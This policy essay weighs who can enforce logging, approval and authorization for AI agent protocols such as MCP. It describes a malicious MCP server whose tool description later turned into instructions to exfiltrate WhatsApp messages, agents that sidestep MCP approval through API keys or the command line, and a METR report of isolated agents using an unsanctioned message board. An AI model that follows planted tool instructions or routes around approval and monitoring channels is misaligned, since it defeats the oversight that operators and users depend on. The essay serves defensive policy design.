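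Checking a server only once, before listing it, would miss later changes. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes an attack in which researchers connected a malicious server and a trusted WhatsApp server to the same client. The malicious server's tool description was harmless at installation. After the second use, it changed to instructions that got the client to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages.

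Application makers have weaker incentives to require records and approval. Chrome's developers imposed Certificate Transparency on other companies, but an AI company that required approval for every deletion would restrict its own product, and its users might prefer a rival that interrupted them less. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, mentions that AI companies are working on "flight plans", which let a user approve a series of actions in advance. These could make approval less annoying, but the company whose agent needs the approval would still decide how they work.

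### Hosting platforms and gateways

A hosting platform can set a rule once for every server it runs, as Smithery did with logins. But none of the 20 reachable servers that Sohail took from the official MCP registry ran on Smithery, so its rule didn't apply to them. Cloudflare, which carried traffic for most of the servers in the whole sample, could apply a rule to more of them, but enforcing it could mean blocking traffic that its customers pay it to deliver.

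*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes a design that Microsoft recommends for companies that run their own gateways. The gateway rejects any call without a valid token for the server being called, and the company keeps a fixed copy of each tool's definition so that it gets an alert if the definition changes. Such an alert could have caught the switch in the WhatsApp attack, but it would not catch a server whose code changed while its tool definitions stayed the same.

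Dhamsania also writes that Microsoft and the NSA both recommend putting identity, permissions and audit logs in a layer in front of every server, but this overstates the NSA's support. The NSA describes security proxies that can interpret MCP traffic as limited and still maturing, and advises caution when using them with sensitive data. It also recommends isolating each tool and checking its inputs. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* likewise argues that companies need controls beyond the gateway.

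### Tool providers

The company that holds the data can always refuse a request, whichever client sends it. It can also limit the damage an agent does with a valid login. The NSA describes users who gave GitHub's MCP server access to all their code. A malicious tool could then read a private project and publish its contents in a public one. Limiting access to a single project would have prevented this.

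OAuth, the login standard that MCP uses, already has an extension called Rich Authorization Requests for narrower permissions. In the earlier example of an employee who wants a taxi for no more than $80, the taxi firm could use this extension to require permission for one payment of up to $80. Another proposed standard, Transaction Tokens, would carry the details of a permission along a chain of agents. According to NIST, it is meant to help ensure that no agent passes on more authority than it received.

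A taxi firm that demanded such tokens today would probably lose bookings to one that didn't, because few agents could supply them. A bank, or the provider of a company's main document store, has more leverage because its customers can't easily take their agents elsewhere. But even a strict provider sees only the calls that reach its own systems, so it can't tell what the agent did with the data afterwards.

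### Enterprise buyers and insurers

Large companies have the clearest reason to pay for oversight, because they bear the loss when their own agents delete the wrong files. They can already control access with MCP's enterprise-managed authorization, and their contracts could require suppliers to preserve trace fields and keep logs for a set time. If several of a supplier's biggest customers asked for the same thing, the supplier might build it for everyone.

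This pressure doesn't help people who use agents at home, because they have no purchasing department. Many give an agent their password. NIST says a business may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer, and concludes that the secure method also has to be the easy one. Buyers also have little reason to let outsiders inspect their records, since a detailed log could help someone sue them.

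Insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that keep records and require approval for risky actions. Cyber insurers already commonly ask applicants about multifactor authentication. But to set the discount, an insurer needs to know how much these controls reduce losses, and agents are too new to have a long claims history. An insurer might instead exclude losses caused by agents, which would make buyers more careful but wouldn't specify which controls to install.

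### What governments have done

So far, US agencies have mostly offered advice on agent protocols and help with standards. In February 2026, NIST began a programme to support industry-led standards, open-source agent protocols and research on agent security (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). This programme deals more directly with the protocols than the other government measures do, because NIST can work with their maintainers, although the maintainers don't have to accept its suggestions.

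That month NIST also published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to connect an action to the person who authorised it. MCP and A2A leave both questions open. The proposed project would begin with agents inside companies, where one organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave the harder case, agents from untrusted outside sources, for later.

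The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In November 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, but it was still inviting comments and had not drafted a project description (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles in October. All this is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents.

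The NSA's (2026) MCP guidance, released on 20 May, advises adopters to log every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, and to scan their networks for MCP servers that staff have set up without permission. It also proposes adding digital signatures and expiry times to the protocol's messages, so that a recipient could detect a message that somebody had altered or sent twice. A company could do this among its own systems, but signatures between companies would need a common format, and the NSA has no authority to make MCP's maintainers adopt one.

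NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) adds ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) These practices concern how an organisation contains its agents and don't change the protocols either.

The US government could use its own purchasing to go further, much as it did when it ordered federal agencies to adopt HTTPS. It would first have to decide what to require. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the government has no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies.

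The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, but its relevant duties don't apply yet. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act also requires human oversight of these systems. The high-risk rules fall on providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and were originally due to take effect in summer 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*.

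The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

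These duties apply to some of MCP's users but not to MCP itself. Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applicants and uses MCP to fetch their files. The company must make sure the agent can keep logs, but MCP's maintainers don't have to change anything. The company could probably comply by logging at its own end, without sending trace fields that its suppliers could use. An ordinary office agent that deletes old drafts is unlikely to count as high-risk.

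### Why agents may be easier to change than older networks

A few companies make the main clients and can update them quickly, whereas RPKI and DNSSEC depended on thousands of network operators and millions of domain owners. MCP's maintainers have released five versions in less than two years, and broke compatibility in the latest one. The IETF, by comparison, took more than a decade to put DMARC on its standards track.

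New versions of the protocol don't update old servers, though. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. Dhamsania adds that servers built in the protocol's first year probably rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped.

AI could do some of the updating. Much of the work in adopting DMARC was finding every service that sent a company's mail. A coding agent could search a company's systems for MCP servers, update their libraries, add trace fields and run the tests. This would make a retrofit much cheaper for companies that want it. But an agent couldn't fix an abandoned server, because nobody would give it access. Somebody would also have to decide who may see a customer database before an agent could write the access rules, and the company would need to check any access controls the agent rewrote.

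### Why agents may be harder

In routing, a computer can check whether an announcement is valid by comparing it with a ROA, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an agent has behaved acceptably. A call that deletes three drafts looks the same whether the employee asked for it or the model misunderstood her.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises its operator's explicit or implicit rules. Applying this definition takes judgement, partly because a gateway can't look up an implicit rule. The definition also excludes actions that follow an attacker's hidden instructions, so whether a deletion counts can depend on why the model did it. A protocol could still enforce simpler rules, such as requiring a person's approval for any deletion, but these would also stop many harmless actions.

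Another difficulty is that a log of an agent's calls may contain medical details or business plans, while ROAs and web certificates are meant to be public. The NSA suggests logging hashes of results where feasible. A company could give an auditor these hashes instead of the results, and later show that a result matched its hash. But a plain hash doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. If the result is a taxi fare in whole dollars, the auditor can hash every number from 1 to 500 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company would have to combine each result with a random secret before hashing it.

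Application makers are also rivals, and some sell the tools that agents use. A rule about which servers a client may reach could therefore exclude a competitor, or appear to. Rivals can still adopt common standards, as the major browser makers did when they eventually required Certificate Transparency. But the browser makers did so years apart, and application makers may too.

Open-weight models are harder to oversee because anyone can download one and run it in their own client. The model's developer can't make that client ask for approval or keep records. A server can still require that client to log in, just as a mailbox provider can reject forged mail from a fraudster's own server. Open-weight models therefore weaken oversight much more at the client than at the server.

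### What an agent can do outside the protocol

Suppose the company's document store holds every MCP deletion until a person approves it. The store may also have an ordinary programming interface (API) and a folder that synchronises with the employee's computer. An agent with an API key could write a short program to delete the drafts. An agent with access to the command line could delete them from the folder. In either case, the MCP server would receive no call, so it could not hold or record the deletions.

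The store might still log the deletion, but under the employee's name. NIST warns that agents on a user's own computer often run under that user's account. An investigator would then see a record of the employee deleting the files and might never learn that an agent was involved.

A network gateway can cover some of these routes if the company sends all its agents' traffic through it. Unless the gateway decrypts the traffic, it can detect that an agent contacted the document store but not whether the agent read or deleted a file. Decryption would solve that problem, but it would also give the gateway's operator access to everything the agents send.

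The document store is in a better position, because all the routes end there. It could apply the same approval rule to its API as to its MCP server, and require each agent to use its own short-lived token. NIST also recommends tying a token to a secret key that its holder must prove it has, so that a stolen token is useless on its own. These measures would still fail if the agent had the employee's password or used a browser where she was already signed in.

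Agents can also communicate where no protocol records it, for example by leaving notes for each other in a shared file. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting agents to their intended channels and to an approved list of network addresses where possible. They also advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their security. Checks in MCP or A2A can't replace these limits, because an agent that has found another channel doesn't need to use the protocol.

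Stricter rules in a protocol could make the problem worse. A developer who finds MCP's approval requests tiresome can give the agent a command-line tool instead. MCP's approval figures would then look excellent even though fewer of the agent's actions went through MCP.

### Three strategies

Those who want more oversight could make it compulsory now, prepare the protocols for later rules, or rely on gateways:

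| Strategy | Cost now | Cost of changing course | Protection in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory rules now | High, because every client and server developer has work to do | High, because developers would have to rebuild what they had just added | Good where software moves to the new version |
| Reserved fields and tested extensions now, rules later | Moderate, and mostly for the maintainers of development kits | Low while use is optional | Little, except among companies that choose to use them |
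| Gateways only | Each company pays for its own | Low at first, but higher once companies have built incompatible systems | Good for those companies' own MCP traffic over the network |

The main argument for mandatory rules now is that the protocols are growing, but the main objection is that the wrong rules might be chosen. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* asks NIST for guidance rather than prescriptive mandates, and warns that people cut corners when security rules are too burdensome. The foundation develops login standards, so it would probably benefit from guidance that pointed companies towards them, but the warning fits what happened with DMARC. If a rule gave outsiders access to agents' records, intruders could also use that access, a risk that the telephone networks' wiretap functions carried too.

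Growth in the number of servers favors mandating a rule early, while uncertainty about the rule favors waiting. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 servers today and 50,000 in a few years, and that adding a rule to an existing server takes 1 unit of work, while building it into a new one takes almost none. A mandate now would take 10,000 units. If the rule turns out to be wrong, which has probability *p*, all 50,000 servers will need changing later, so the expected total is 10,000 + 50,000*p* units.

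Waiting without preparing costs 50,000, so an immediate mandate is cheaper if the chance of a mistake is below 80%. If reserving fields costs 0.1 per server today and reduces the later cost to 0.4 per server, preparation costs 1,000 + 20,000, or 21,000 in total. An immediate mandate is cheaper than preparation only if the chance of a mistake is below 22%.

MCP's record suggests that the chance is higher than that for anything new, since even its login rules needed repeated changes, and the web had already largely solved login. Methods for recording delegated authority are much less mature. However, the calculation leaves out any harm that agents do before the later rule is in place. If that harm is large, even an imperfect mandate could be worthwhile.

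Different strategies therefore suit different kinds of oversight. Development kits can require logins by default now, as Padilla recommends, because logins are mature enough. For delegation and shared records, it makes more sense to reserve fields for the person an agent acts for, the limits on the job and proof of approval, and to have ordinary software use those fields from the start. In the meantime, gateways can protect individual companies, and each company can change its own rules within a day if they work badly.

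Preparation also needs someone who will eventually impose the rule. The makers of the main clients could announce a date after which their products will refuse to use any tool that deletes data or spends money unless its server supports the new fields. Server developers would then have a reason to test the fields before the deadline. Without a date, many would probably add the fields without ever acting on them, as domain owners did with `p=none`.
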